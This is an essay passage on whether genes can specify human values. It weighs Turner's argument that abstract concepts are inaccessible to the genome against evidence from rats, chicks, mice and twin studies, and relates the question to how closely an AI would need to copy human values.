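Yudkowsky has given a good reason to doubt that genes contain a complex list of what adults value. In a 2022 conversation with Scott Alexander, published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he estimated how much information genes could supply to the brain. A reader could easily conclude that genes do contain such a list from *[SEQ RERUN] Thou Art Godshatter*, a notice for a later rereading of Yudkowsky's essay, which summarizes the essay as the evolutionary psychology behind "the complexity of human values".

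The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky assumed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. An adult brain has around 100 trillion synapses. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 1.7 million times as much. Both percentages are guesses, but even the whole genome would be more than 16,000 times too small. The details of an adult's values, such as whom she loves and which music she can't stand, have to come mostly from her experience.

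Still, 7.5 megabytes holds as much text as about fifteen novels, so genes have room for many nudges. Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that whatever develops through experience needs little help from genes. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. Cold air contains no instructions for making fur, and these animals need more inborn machinery than ones that always grow a thick coat, because they must also sense the cold. He thinks kindness in children is similar, in that the right upbringing brings it out but the machinery for it is already there.

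The opposite error is to expect adult values to be as simple as the circuits that helped to form them, for example by claiming that a mathematician only really wants to satisfy her curiosity and be admired. Those rewards may well have led her to mathematics, but she now wants to find a proof, and she would probably refuse a drug that made her feel as though she had solved a famous problem.

The source of human values' complexity affects how closely an AI would have to copy them. Turner suggests that human values seem complicated because many fairly simple parts of the brain bargain with each other. He imagines a version of someone who grew up with the rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He thinks the person and this other version would get along well enough, and could agree to keep rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. If he is right, an AI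 might need only a rough copy of human values.

The reader with the bullet analogy was less confident. He argued that two sets of values could work equally well under ancestral conditions and still be terrible by each other's standards once someone pursued either to the limit. Humans also shape their own surroundings, so small differences would grow. In Turner's example, both versions are willing to compromise, but a real AI might not be.

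### Explanations that compete and explanations that don't

In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner let an 11-month-old boy known as Little Albert play with a white rat. Then, each time he touched the rat, they struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him. After several repetitions, the sight of the rat alone made him cry and crawl away. A rabbit, a dog and a Santa Claus mask with a cotton beard upset him too.

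The noise explains why Albert came to fear the rat, but not why loud noises frighten babies. An ancestral explanation is plausible for that, since sudden noises often meant danger. These two explanations are compatible, so it would be a mistake to choose between them. An inborn fear of rats would conflict with the learning explanation, and it would predict that Albert was afraid from the start. He wasn't, although one baby is little evidence about babies in general.

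Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed a case in which the explanations do compete. When parents punish children for stealing, most grow up with a genuine aversion to it, while a few learn only to avoid getting caught. Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might be enough to explain this. A five-year-old is bad at judging when he can get away with something, so he gets caught even when he feels safe. His brain settles on "never steal" and doesn't revisit the rule when he is older and more cunning. Yudkowsky thought children have a lot of inborn machinery for this particular problem.

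If Alexander's story is right, an unusually sly child who rarely gets caught should grow up with a weaker aversion to stealing. In Yudkowsky's story, such a child could still develop a normal conscience but might not, because he also speculated that children who never suffer for behaving badly may have an inborn tendency to become spoiled adults. An upbringing unlike anything our ancestors experienced would be a better test, since we could not have evolved an inborn response to it. Twin studies, which compare people who share more of their genes with people who share fewer, address a related question.

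Yudkowsky's own evidence is mixed. He cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human, which was not a controlled experiment. He also mentioned a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do much better when the rule is about catching cheaters. The usual explanation is an inborn ability to detect cheaters, but anyone who grew up with other children has also had plenty of practice at it.

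Alexander then asked whether an engineer could build a network with the size and structure of a human brain, give it the same data as a child, and get the same aversion to stealing. He expected the answer to be yes, almost by definition, but Yudkowsky said no. Yudkowsky's explanation made Alexander suspect a "level confusion between evolutionary-learning and childhood-learning", and he found it when he reread the exchange. He realized that the two kinds of learning happen at different times and by different algorithms in humans, whereas in AI a single training process does both. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain the confusion, but he doubted that such training alone would produce AGI.

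## Can genes specify a desire for something that must be learned?

Alexander and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much inborn machinery a child needs to develop an aversion to stealing. Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't attach a desire or an aversion directly to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Nobody is born with the concept of stealing, so his argument would rule out much of this machinery.

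He compares genes to engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. A trained network will probably contain a pattern of activity that stands for trees. In principle, the engineers could write a program that reads this pattern and rewards the network for believing that there are more trees. But they would have to write the program before training, when the pattern doesn't exist, and nobody can predict where in the network it will appear or what form it will take.

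A child's genes are in place years before she learns what death is or who belongs to her family. If the cortex starts out locally random, these concepts will end up in different circuits in different people. Even the broad area that handles language varies from one person to another. So Turner thinks genes can't specify a circuit that becomes active exactly when someone thinks about death. He thinks inborn circuits also can't detect things like thoughts about one's family, thoughts about cheating on a partner, or the belief that someone else has higher status.

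Sensory signals are different because the nerve cells that carry them from the eye or the tongue are in predictable places. Genes could specify a circuit that takes input from the retina and triggers a reward in response to a cute face. According to Turner, genes can therefore reward a sweet taste or a crude face pattern, but not the thought of one's daughter.

Turner's argument is compatible with much of the godshatter account. Love for one's children can still be an evolved desire, but if Turner is right, selection must have produced it through a combination of learning and something cruder than a circuit for loving one's children.

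Turner also thinks people are too quick to say that evolution "hardcoded" a common trait. The language model GPT-3 was bad at judging whether a string of digits contained an even number of ones, but its designers hadn't built in that weakness. One commenter gave a human example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. When researchers tested people in 16 societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari weren't fooled at all. A psychologist who tested only Americans might well have concluded that the illusion was inborn.

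### People who are blind from birth

Genes might not need to specify a concept's exact location in the brain if the concept always formed in the same place relative to others. For example, the brain could learn to detect edges in one area, shapes in the next, and people in a third. An inborn circuit could then locate the concept of a person by its usual distance from the circuits for edges.

Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit that relied on the usual location would miss their concept of a person. If caring about others depended on that circuit, blind people would care less, but they don't. Turner concludes that either the circuit doesn't exist or it isn't an important reason why people care about each other.

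Pope made a related argument on AXRP. Most blind people in ancestral times probably died young, so there was little selection for brains adapted to blindness. Yet blind and sighted people have much the same morality, which he takes as a sign that people can learn human values from quite different experiences.

Both arguments work well against a circuit that depends on location, but less well against inborn guidance in general, since a blind baby still hears voices and feels someone holding her. If genes supply several crude signals for the presence of a person, losing one might make little difference.

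### Finding a concept by what activates it

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a way for genes to pick out a concept wherever it forms in the brain. Suppose genes could encode ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some mechanism could show it these pictures and find the nerve cell that responded most strongly. That cell would probably stand for trees, and the mechanism could connect it to a reward. The commenter used the pictures only to illustrate the idea that a few rough constraints might be enough to select a concept without defining it.

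For death, the constraints might be that it follows serious illness and pain, that it resembles dreamless sleep, and that a person can no longer affect anything after it. Turner replied that several of these ideas are just as inaccessible as death. He compared the proposal to ideas for aligning AI that nobody can immediately refute but that fail when tried.

Pope objected that cultures have very different notions of death. The commenter answered that cultures agree on the part that mattered to our ancestors: a dead lion can't kill anyone, and even people who believe in ghosts accept that ghosts find it harder to do ordinary things than living people do. A mechanism could detect this common core even in the brain of someone who believed in ghosts.

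Pope and the commenter both cited children as evidence. The commenter pointed out that toddlers, who don't yet have a well-formed picture of the world, endanger themselves without apparent fear of death. Pope said that older children often have to be told that death is bad and that the dead person isn't just asleep or far away. If an aversion to death were inborn, it should appear as soon as they grasp the concept. Pope doesn't think an inborn aversion is needed. He would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, though evolution never prepared him for that, because he can foresee that it would be bad for the other things he values, as death would be.

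Pope's explanation is simpler, and the commenter conceded that fear of death might come from other fears. But those fears, such as the fear of losing all influence over events, are fairly abstract too, so the same question applies to them. The commenter's proposal has a serious gap, because nobody has identified anything in the brain that would carry out the search.

### Bodily signals as a bridge

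Another reply starts from the fact that animals controlled their bodies long before they had a cortex. Genes already specified circuits for hunger, pain and alarm, and the cortex evolved on top of these. It learns to predict signals from the body just as it learns to predict sights and sounds. When a person sees a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, her learned idea of what he might do sets off the old alarm reaction. Genes didn't have to locate the concept of an armed man, because learning connected it to the alarm circuit. (Byrnes's thought assessors work in much the same way.)

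A later review called the essay's neglect of this mechanism the "central confusion". Turner agreed that he should have discussed the mechanism, but he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

The same kind of bridge might explain jealousy, which Turner has said he can't explain. One commenter suggested that it develops in two steps. Inborn responses to faces and bodies first produce an attraction to a particular person. Other inborn circuits respond to signs of interest, such as gazes, smiles and tone of voice. When these signs pass between that person and someone else, the circuits help to pick out the learned idea that "the subject of my desire is attracted to another." The commenter called this *proxy matching*, in which a simple inborn detector needs to match the intended concept only roughly, and only until the learned circuit takes over.

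Turner found such proposals hard to believe because he couldn't think of a proxy reliable enough to track something like being cheated. The commenter didn't claim that proxies were perfectly reliable. If they are crude, they should sometimes attach a desire to the wrong thing, as when someone gets angry at a chair or a young bird follows a human instead of its mother.

By 2023 Pope had accepted much of this. He said on AXRP that genes can create "learned pointers" to parts of the world model by using anything that tends to accompany a concept. For example, if people are often angry when they are hungry or in pain, then whatever in the world model accompanies both hunger and pain is more likely to be anger than something else. This resembles the commenter's proposal for death, though Pope applied it to emotions, which have effects throughout the brain and body.

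Part of the remaining dispute is about words. Another reader suggested that genes could make a baby's brain store the face she sees most often in early childhood, or the faces of people who smell a little like amniotic fluid, and connect these to reward. Turner agreed that genes could do this but denied that it would locate the concept of family. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that one person might call a method roundabout while another calls it specifying a desire directly. Turner and Pope care about the distinction because they want to know the mechanism. If genes have a reliable way of attaching desires to learned concepts, AI developers might be able to copy it. If they don't, people come to care about each other with only crude signals as guidance, and developers might be able to instill desires with crude signals too.

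### Turner's changing estimates

Turner has put a probability on being wrong, and he has revised it three times:

| Date | Chance that genes reach such mental events | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original essay, 2022 | Under 4% | Selection might have found some unforeseen method |
| Later in 2022 | About 8% | A conversation with Ngo |
| August 2022 | 3% | Criticism of the idea of instinct from the 1950s |
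| October 2024 | 30% | Gradient routing |

The first figure is for a circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. The later figures are for genes having access to several interesting mental events.

The criticism from the 1950s concerned pecking, which chicks do soon after they hatch. The biologist Konrad Lorenz considered it innate, but the psychologist Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman warned that calling a behavior innate can end the investigation before anyone understands how the behavior develops. This is good advice, but it is a weak reason to lower the estimate, because a chick that has practiced in the egg still hatches ready to peck without ever having received food for it.

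The 2024 change is more interesting because it came from an experiment Turner had worked on. *Gradient routing* is a way of training a neural network in which the trainer chooses which parts of the network each piece of training data can change. In the earlier example of the agent that learned to grasp a pouch, the trainer would multiply each weight change by 1 or 0, depending on what the agent was learning from.

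Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried this on a language model with 303 million adjustable numbers. Each layer of such a model passes a long list of values to the next, and normally no single value has a clear meaning. Whenever the word to predict was "California", they let most of the middle and later layers learn only through the first value on the list. After training, the word most closely associated with that value was "California". The next closest included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had received no special treatment. Adding a number to that value alone was enough to make the model write about California.

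A concept had therefore formed in a place chosen before training, and related concepts had ended up there too. If brains can do something similar, genes could make whatever a baby learns while looking at a face change mainly one region of the cortex, and could connect that region to the reward circuitry in advance. The genes might then not have to find the concept of a person.

But Cloud and colleagues knew which word was "California", whereas genes would need a signal to mark the right moments for learning. A face pattern could mark moments with other people, but it is much harder to think of a signal for moments when someone has been cheated. Turner himself says it isn't clear that genes can or do direct learning to particular areas in this way. With his 30% estimate, he still thinks his original conclusion is more likely than not.

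### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

One animal experiment comes close to testing the argument. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to associate a metal lever with a disgusting taste. The lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon nibbled at the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the far wall.

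After at least 50 pairings of each kind, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, but without salt or sugar, so the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good. They approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed it, nibbled it, and pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third lever. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, their aversion to the salt lever partly returned.

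This is a problem for a simple version of shard theory, because the rats' experiences with the salt lever had all been unpleasant. If reward only made some actions more likely and others less likely, as in the REINFORCE example, the rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted salt in their new state.

The result is equally hard to explain by evolution alone, since no rat inherits knowledge of metal levers. Each rat had to learn that this lever signaled salt. The attraction to salt when the body lacks sodium is inborn.

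Robinson and Berridge describe the combination with a formula. Leaving out a term for later events, it is

pull of the lever now = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2. If lack of sodium raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm of κ is about 3, and the lever's pull becomes +1. These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula doesn't explain why κ rose for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that the rat remembers the taste that followed each lever, separately from how unpleasant it was.

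Pope accepted the experiment when he discussed it on AXRP. He thinks genes supply the rule that salt cures a lack of salt, because rats that had to learn it by trial and error might die before they found any. In his account, the brain learns to predict a salty taste in the mouth, and that prediction serves as a pointer to whatever in the world model leads to salt. He relied on Byrnes's post *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which Byrnes now says contains "lots of mistakes and confusions".

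Byrnes's replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), keeps the main idea. The learned part of the brain predicts that salt is coming, regardless of how much sodium the body has. The inborn part responds to this prediction differently depending on the sodium level.

Turner's argument still holds, because saltiness is a taste, and taste signals arrive in a predictable place. But the experiment weakens the conclusion that genes can reward tastes but not thoughts. If a rat's brain has learned to predict a taste, an inborn circuit can make anything that leads to the prediction attractive, including a lever that the genes couldn't have specified.

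Twelve rats are a small sample, although nearly all of them behaved the same way and other studies agree. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that lacked salt and sought out a sour or bitter drink that had once contained it, although they had not yet tasted salt while deprived of it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine cells, which are part of the brain's reward circuitry, below its usual level. In rats that lacked sodium, salt made the same cells more active than sugar did. So the reward for a taste depends partly on the state of the body.

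Byrnes mentions another possible explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point while growing up, and their food probably tasted a little salty. If so, they could have learned then that salt is good when they lack it, and later applied this to the lever. He doesn't think this happened, but he considers it worth checking.

### Rats that had to learn about sugar water

Other experiments had the opposite result. In one that Byrnes describes, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Sugar water would have been the better choice, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer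 the lever.

The purely learned account explains this result well. The rats knew that the lever brought sugar water, and their brains contain an inborn circuit that makes drinking rewarding when they are thirsty. But this circuit didn't affect their plans until they had drunk sugar water while thirsty.

Byrnes's main explanation for the difference is timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. The thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser, open a flap and drink. Byrnes thinks predictions of bodily events such as a salty taste fade quickly with delay or distraction, while a general sense that a plan is good extends much further into the future. This general sense has to be learned from experience.

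A detail in one of Balleine's experiments supports him. Rats that had learned to get food while very hungry kept pressing the lever eagerly when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Their lack of hunger affected the last step and not the earlier one. (The flap may also have smelled of food, but a later experiment on timing found a similar pattern.)

An experiment from 1983 seems at first to contradict this. Rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half of them, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the other half, it was the reverse. When the experimenters made the rats salt-deficient, the rats pressed the lever more if they had often had salt water in that cage. But the rats whose lever had only ever brought plain water pressed it as much as the others. Byrnes suggests that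 just being in the cage led the rats to expect salt, which made them eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to try.

Dickinson noticed the same gap between plan and reaction in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes admits that bodily predictions can extend further into the future in humans than this story suggests. Once Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the idea of eating it later would probably have made him feel sick.

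If Byrnes is right, an inborn circuit can give an animal a desire for something it had to learn about, but in rats this works best when the thing is only seconds away. Desires for more distant things depend on experience, as shard theory holds. Humans can apparently feel disgust or longing just by thinking about something, so genes may influence humans' plans more than rats'. But nobody has tested this with an experiment as clean as the one with the salt lever.

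### Chicks that have never seen a face

Newly hatched chicks are useful for finding out what is inborn because experimenters can keep them in the dark until the test. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) points out that human babies have usually seen faces for hours before anyone can test them. In *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), two-day-old chicks that had never seen another chick or the experimenter's face preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled versions with the same colors.

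They are attracted to a very simple pattern, which *Origins of Knowledge* (2015) describes as two eye-like spots above a mouth-like spot. Human newborns follow this pattern with their eyes more than they follow an upside-down or scrambled version. According to *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), even newly hatched tortoises prefer it.

The chicks' preference can't come from past rewards, at least not from rewards involving faces. This is consistent with Turner's view, since his own example of something genes can specify was a circuit that detects cute faces. But it does refute the claim that all social preferences are learned.

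A chick has to learn which hen is its mother. It does this by *imprinting*, which means becoming attached to something it sees early in life and following it. The inborn part is so imprecise that a chick can imprint on a human. Turner and Pope accept that imprinting works roughly this way, and Turner adds that it relies on things the chick can see directly. Imprinting doesn't require genes to locate an abstract concept of "mother".

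In monkeys, too, experience narrows an inborn preference for faces. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) reports that Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing any faces still preferred faces, whether human or monkey. After they saw only one kind, their preference shifted toward that kind.

Inborn preferences can also be more specific than a preference for three spots. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of hens made only of moving dots to chicks with no visual experience. Female chicks preferred pairs that faced each other to pairs that stood back to back. Males had no preference, which Zanon and colleagues had expected because male chickens are less social. A visual circuit could still detect this arrangement without any concept of two animals interacting. But someone listing what a simple inborn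 circuit could respond to probably wouldn't have thought of it, so Turner's difficulty in imagining good proxies is only weak evidence that there aren't any.

Inborn preferences may also shape learning without reward. Pope suggested on AXRP that babies have an inborn tendency to look at faces, and so learn more about people than about other things. One commenter described a similar theory about snakes and spiders. People may inherit a tendency to notice such shapes rather than a fear of the animals, and this tendency makes them more likely to learn the fear.

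### Parenting in mice

The strongest case for an inborn social desire comes from mice. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a group of cells in the hypothalamus that are active when mice look after pups. Mice that lost many of these cells became worse parents. Males that have never mated usually attack pups, but they groomed the pups instead when the researchers activated these cells.

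These males had never been rewarded for grooming pups, so it is hard to see how a learned shard could have produced the behavior. The circuit for it must have already been present, needing only the right signal to activate it. The results support the earlier objection about new mothers to shard theory.

Pups have a distinctive smell and make distinctive sounds, and a circuit can respond to these without a concept of offspring, so information inaccessibility isn't a problem in this case. A mouse can also care for pups that aren't its own. Humans probably inherited some version of these cells, but a human parent also worries about a grown daughter in another city, whom she can't see or smell. Inherited circuits could contribute to that worry only if learning had connected them to the thought of the daughter. The rats learned to connect a lever with a taste that followed within seconds, but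 a parent's brain would have to form a connection that lasts for decades.

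## What the heritability of values shows

Experimenters can hatch chicks in the dark to find out what they want without experience, but nobody can do this with babies, so most of the evidence on how genes affect human values comes from comparing relatives. In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used this evidence against shard theory. He argued that twin and genomic studies find that people's values are partly *heritable*, including abstract political, religious and moral ones. He thought this was inconsistent with a theory in which people build their values out of a few crude rewards.

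Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cited a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million twin pairs, which found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same home usually made little difference to these traits. He concluded that shard theory comes close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate, though he granted that the theory allows for some inborn rewards.

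He also argued that if genes set up the reward circuitry before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Brain scans of relatives suggest that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex, which he took to refute the assumption that the cortex starts out locally random.

### From twin correlations to a percentage

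Identical twins have almost the same genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes are a likely reason.

Researchers measure the trait in many pairs and calculate a correlation for each kind of twin, where 1 means that twins always match and 0 means that they are no more alike than strangers. A Norwegian twin study, *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, describes the usual way of dividing up the variation:

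- *A* is the part that comes from genes whose effects simply add up.
- *C* is the shared environment, which means everything other than genes that makes twins alike.
- *E* is the unique environment, which means everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement.

The three parts add up to 1. Identical twins have all of *A* and *C* in common, and fraternal twins have half of *A* and all of *C*:

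*r*(identical) = *A* + *C*

*r*(fraternal) = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives Falconer's formula:

*A* = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)]

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30. Then *A*, the heritability, is 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, or 40%. *C* is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and *E* is the remaining 0.50.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

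| Assumption | Effect on the estimate if it is false |
|---|---|
| Identical twins don't have more similar environments just because they are identical | *A* is too high |
| Couples don't resemble each other in the trait | *A* is too low and *C* too high |
| The effects of genes add up, whatever other genes a person has | *A* is too high and *C* too low |
| Genes have the same effects in every family | Some of the family's influence counts as genetic |

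Small errors matter because the formula doubles them. If special treatment had added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the true value of *A* would be 0.30. If instead people chose partners like themselves, so that fraternal twins shared 60% of the relevant genetic influences rather than half, the same two correlations would give an *A* of 0.50 and a *C* of zero.

The first assumption is often misunderstood. Byrnes explains in *Heritability* (January 2025) that parents can treat identical twins more alike without violating it, if they do so because the twins behave more alike. The treatment is then one of the ways the twins' genes affect them. Studies of twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal generally support the assumption.

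### Figures for values and attitudes

Political attitudes have received the most study. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) summarizes earlier estimates for two of them. For authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and established customs, genes account for 30% to 50% of the variation and the twins' shared environment for 10% to 30%. For social dominance, a preference for some groups ranking above others, genes account for about 30% on average and shared environment for about 10%.

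The estimates behind these averages differ widely. In one earlier German study, which corrected for measurement error, identical twins correlated at 0.66 in social dominance and fraternal twins at 0.62. Falconer's formula then gives a heritability of only 8%. For authoritarianism the correlations were 0.88 and 0.60, which gives 56%.

Kandler and colleagues used data from 1,440 German twin families, including parents and other siblings, which let them relax some of the usual assumptions. They found that genes accounted for similar total shares of the variation in the two attitudes. But parents also passed on authoritarianism through the home they provided. About 17% of its variation came from genes and home influencing children in the same direction, and it would be arbitrary to credit that share to either one. For example, an authoritarian father may give his daughter both genes that incline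 her to obedience and a strict upbringing.

The researchers had expected the genetic share to rise between the ages of 15 and 27, as Miller's argument would suggest. It didn't rise significantly, though they caution that their samples may have been too small to detect a change. Earlier studies of conservatism did find hardly any genetic influence in adolescents and a substantial one in adults. For authoritarianism, the environment that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings clearly became more influential, perhaps because twins have the same friends and talk about politics together.

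In a smaller study, *Born to Fear the Machine?* (2025), Tan, He and colleagues asked 162 pairs of Chinese twins about robots and AI, which our ancestors never encountered. They estimated heritability at 49% for feeling comfortable with robots, 32% for worrying about what robots will do to society, and 27% for personal unease around them. They fitted no genetic model for three other kinds of anxiety, including the fear that AI will take people's jobs, because identical twins were not significantly more alike in these than fraternal twins.

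The same twins also answered questions about morality. Respect for authority had an estimated heritability of 23%, but the raw correlations were 0.42 for identical twins and −0.01 for fraternal twins. From these correlations, Falconer's formula would give a heritability of 86% and an impossible −44% for the shared environment, which shows how unreliable the formula is with so few pairs. For caring about others' suffering and for fairness, even identical twins were no more alike than strangers. This counts against the claim that all values are heritable, although a larger sample might give a different answer.

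Studies that measure DNA directly give much lower heritability estimates. According to *Personality Genomics*, common genetic variants account for about 5% to 15% of the variation in personality traits, with a median of about 10%. Twin studies put the heritability of personality at around 40%. Part of the gap may come from rare variants that the DNA studies miss. Byrnes suspects that most of the gap for personality comes from genes whose effects depend on each other. When a reader asked Miller for genomic studies of political, religious and moral values, he agreed there were no very good ones yet.

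### How much shared upbringing adds

The shared environment seems to have almost no effect on adult personality. Adoptive siblings end up hardly more alike than strangers, and identical twins who grew up apart are about as similar as those who grew up together. The same may be true of how people behave in close relationships, which many psychologists trace to parenting. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites a large study that found heritabilities of 45% for anxious attachment and 39% for avoidant attachment, with no contribution from the shared environment.

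Byrnes cites studies in which upbringing strongly affected people's political party and religious affiliation but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. He suggests that people take their party from the place where they grew up, then find a position within it that suits them.

These results are a better objection to shard theory than heritability itself is. Siblings raised in the same home share many rewards, and Turner compared values to a crystal whose early lattice constrains its later growth. If early shards had that much influence, adoptive siblings should still resemble each other as adults.

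Byrnes, who also thinks that people learn their desires from rewards, answers in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that parents control few of the rewards that matter. They may praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have 3,000 of them. People also keep learning after they leave home. They try new friends, jobs and places, and gradually settle into whatever their own reward circuitry favors. On this account, desires can be both learned and heritable, but childhood is less decisive than the crystal suggests.

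The twin and adoption studies mostly compare ordinary homes within one country, so they can't rule out large effects from severe neglect or from anything that nearly every family does.

### How genes can shape learned values

Pope was surprised that Miller saw shard theory as a blank-slate theory. His own rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes exert this influence, given that they can't directly locate learned concepts, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

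Turner had already answered a similar objection by pointing to mathematical ability. It is heritable, but our ancestors gained little from it, so he doubts that genes encode any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how the nerve cells there are first connected. He expects heritable biases to have similar explanations.

The same point accounts for most of the evidence from brain scans. Byrnes agrees with Miller that genes lay out the large-scale wiring of the cortex, but that layout can make some things easier to learn without containing any knowledge of them. Engineers choose the layout of an image-recognition network, for example, and it still starts with random connection strengths and has to learn what a dog looks like.

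Genes can also change the strength of rewards. Byrnes imagines Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a sheltered child, she never hears such ideas. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more, and eventually comes across arguments that appeal to her. Her genes therefore influence her politics more at 30 than at 10. On this account, a theory of learned values predicts the rise in heritability with age that Miller used against it. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward could make someone receptive to authoritarianism.

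Genes can also affect traits less directly. A person whose genes make her small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be anxious. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low test scores, even though they don't affect the brain. If some people are born with a stronger tendency to notice snakes than others, a fear of snakes could be highly heritable even though everyone who has it learned it.

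### Differences between people and desires everyone has

Heritability measures how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences, but godshatter concerns desires that nearly everyone has. Byrnes points out that genes build arms, yet the heritability of arm number is low because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident. Likewise, if all babies had exactly the same sugar circuit, the liking for sweetness it produces would have a heritability of zero, even though it would clearly be an evolved desire.

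Selection tends to reduce heritability. In the simple model used earlier for the spread of a gene, the variation that a gene causes is proportional to *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of the population with and without the better variant. The product is 0.25 when half the population has the variant and 0.0099 when 99% do, a fall of 96%. A desire that selection has favored strongly for a long time may therefore show little heritability, unless new mutations or changing conditions keep people different.

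A learned value can be highly heritable for the opposite reason. Suppose the variation in some political attitude across a population is 4 units genetic and 6 units environmental, so heritability is 40%. If every school then starts teaching the same curriculum and environmental variation falls to 3, heritability rises to 57%, though nobody's genes have changed and people still learn the attitude the same way. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against discussing heritability as if it were an evolved biological constant. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, call it one of the most misleading terms in the history of science, because it doesn't identify what causes a trait or measure how much genes contribute to its development.

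That goes too far if it means the twin studies are worthless, because they give good reason to think that genetic differences affect what people value. Any account of learned desires has to allow for this. But Miller himself says that behavior genetics explains variation in a trait, not how the trait develops, and shard theory is about development. His figures also give little support to godshatter, since a heritable difference in how people feel about robots can't be an adaptation to robots.

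Twin studies within one culture also cannot measure what that culture teaches everyone. American opinion on gay marriage changed within a few decades, far too fast for selection to have caused it. Differences of opinion could have been equally heritable before and after the change.

### Findings that would separate the accounts

A more useful twin study would measure responses to rewards as well as values. Researchers could record how strongly infant twins respond to smiles, praise and novelty, then ask them about their values as adults. If genes affect values mainly through rewards, most of the heritability of values should disappear among people with similar responses. If a specific value, such as loyalty to kin, remained just as heritable, genes would probably be affecting it in some other way. However, nobody has a complete list of inborn rewards, so a skeptic could always say that the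 study had left one out.

To study desires that everyone shares, researchers would need to compare people whose lives rewarded different things. If people developed the same specific desire even in societies that consistently discouraged it, that would be evidence against shard theory and for more detailed inborn machinery. Identical twins raised in very different cultures would be ideal to compare, but few exist.

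Miller also points to traits that appear late, such as sexual jealousy and parental care. Their timing alone doesn't show whether they are learned, because the reward circuitry may itself mature. Byrnes thinks it does, as when sex drive increases at puberty. A better test is whether a desire appears before any related rewarding experience. The male mice that groomed pups when researchers activated certain cells passed that test, but no twin study of human values has applied it.

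## Does training an AI resemble evolution or a lifetime of learning?

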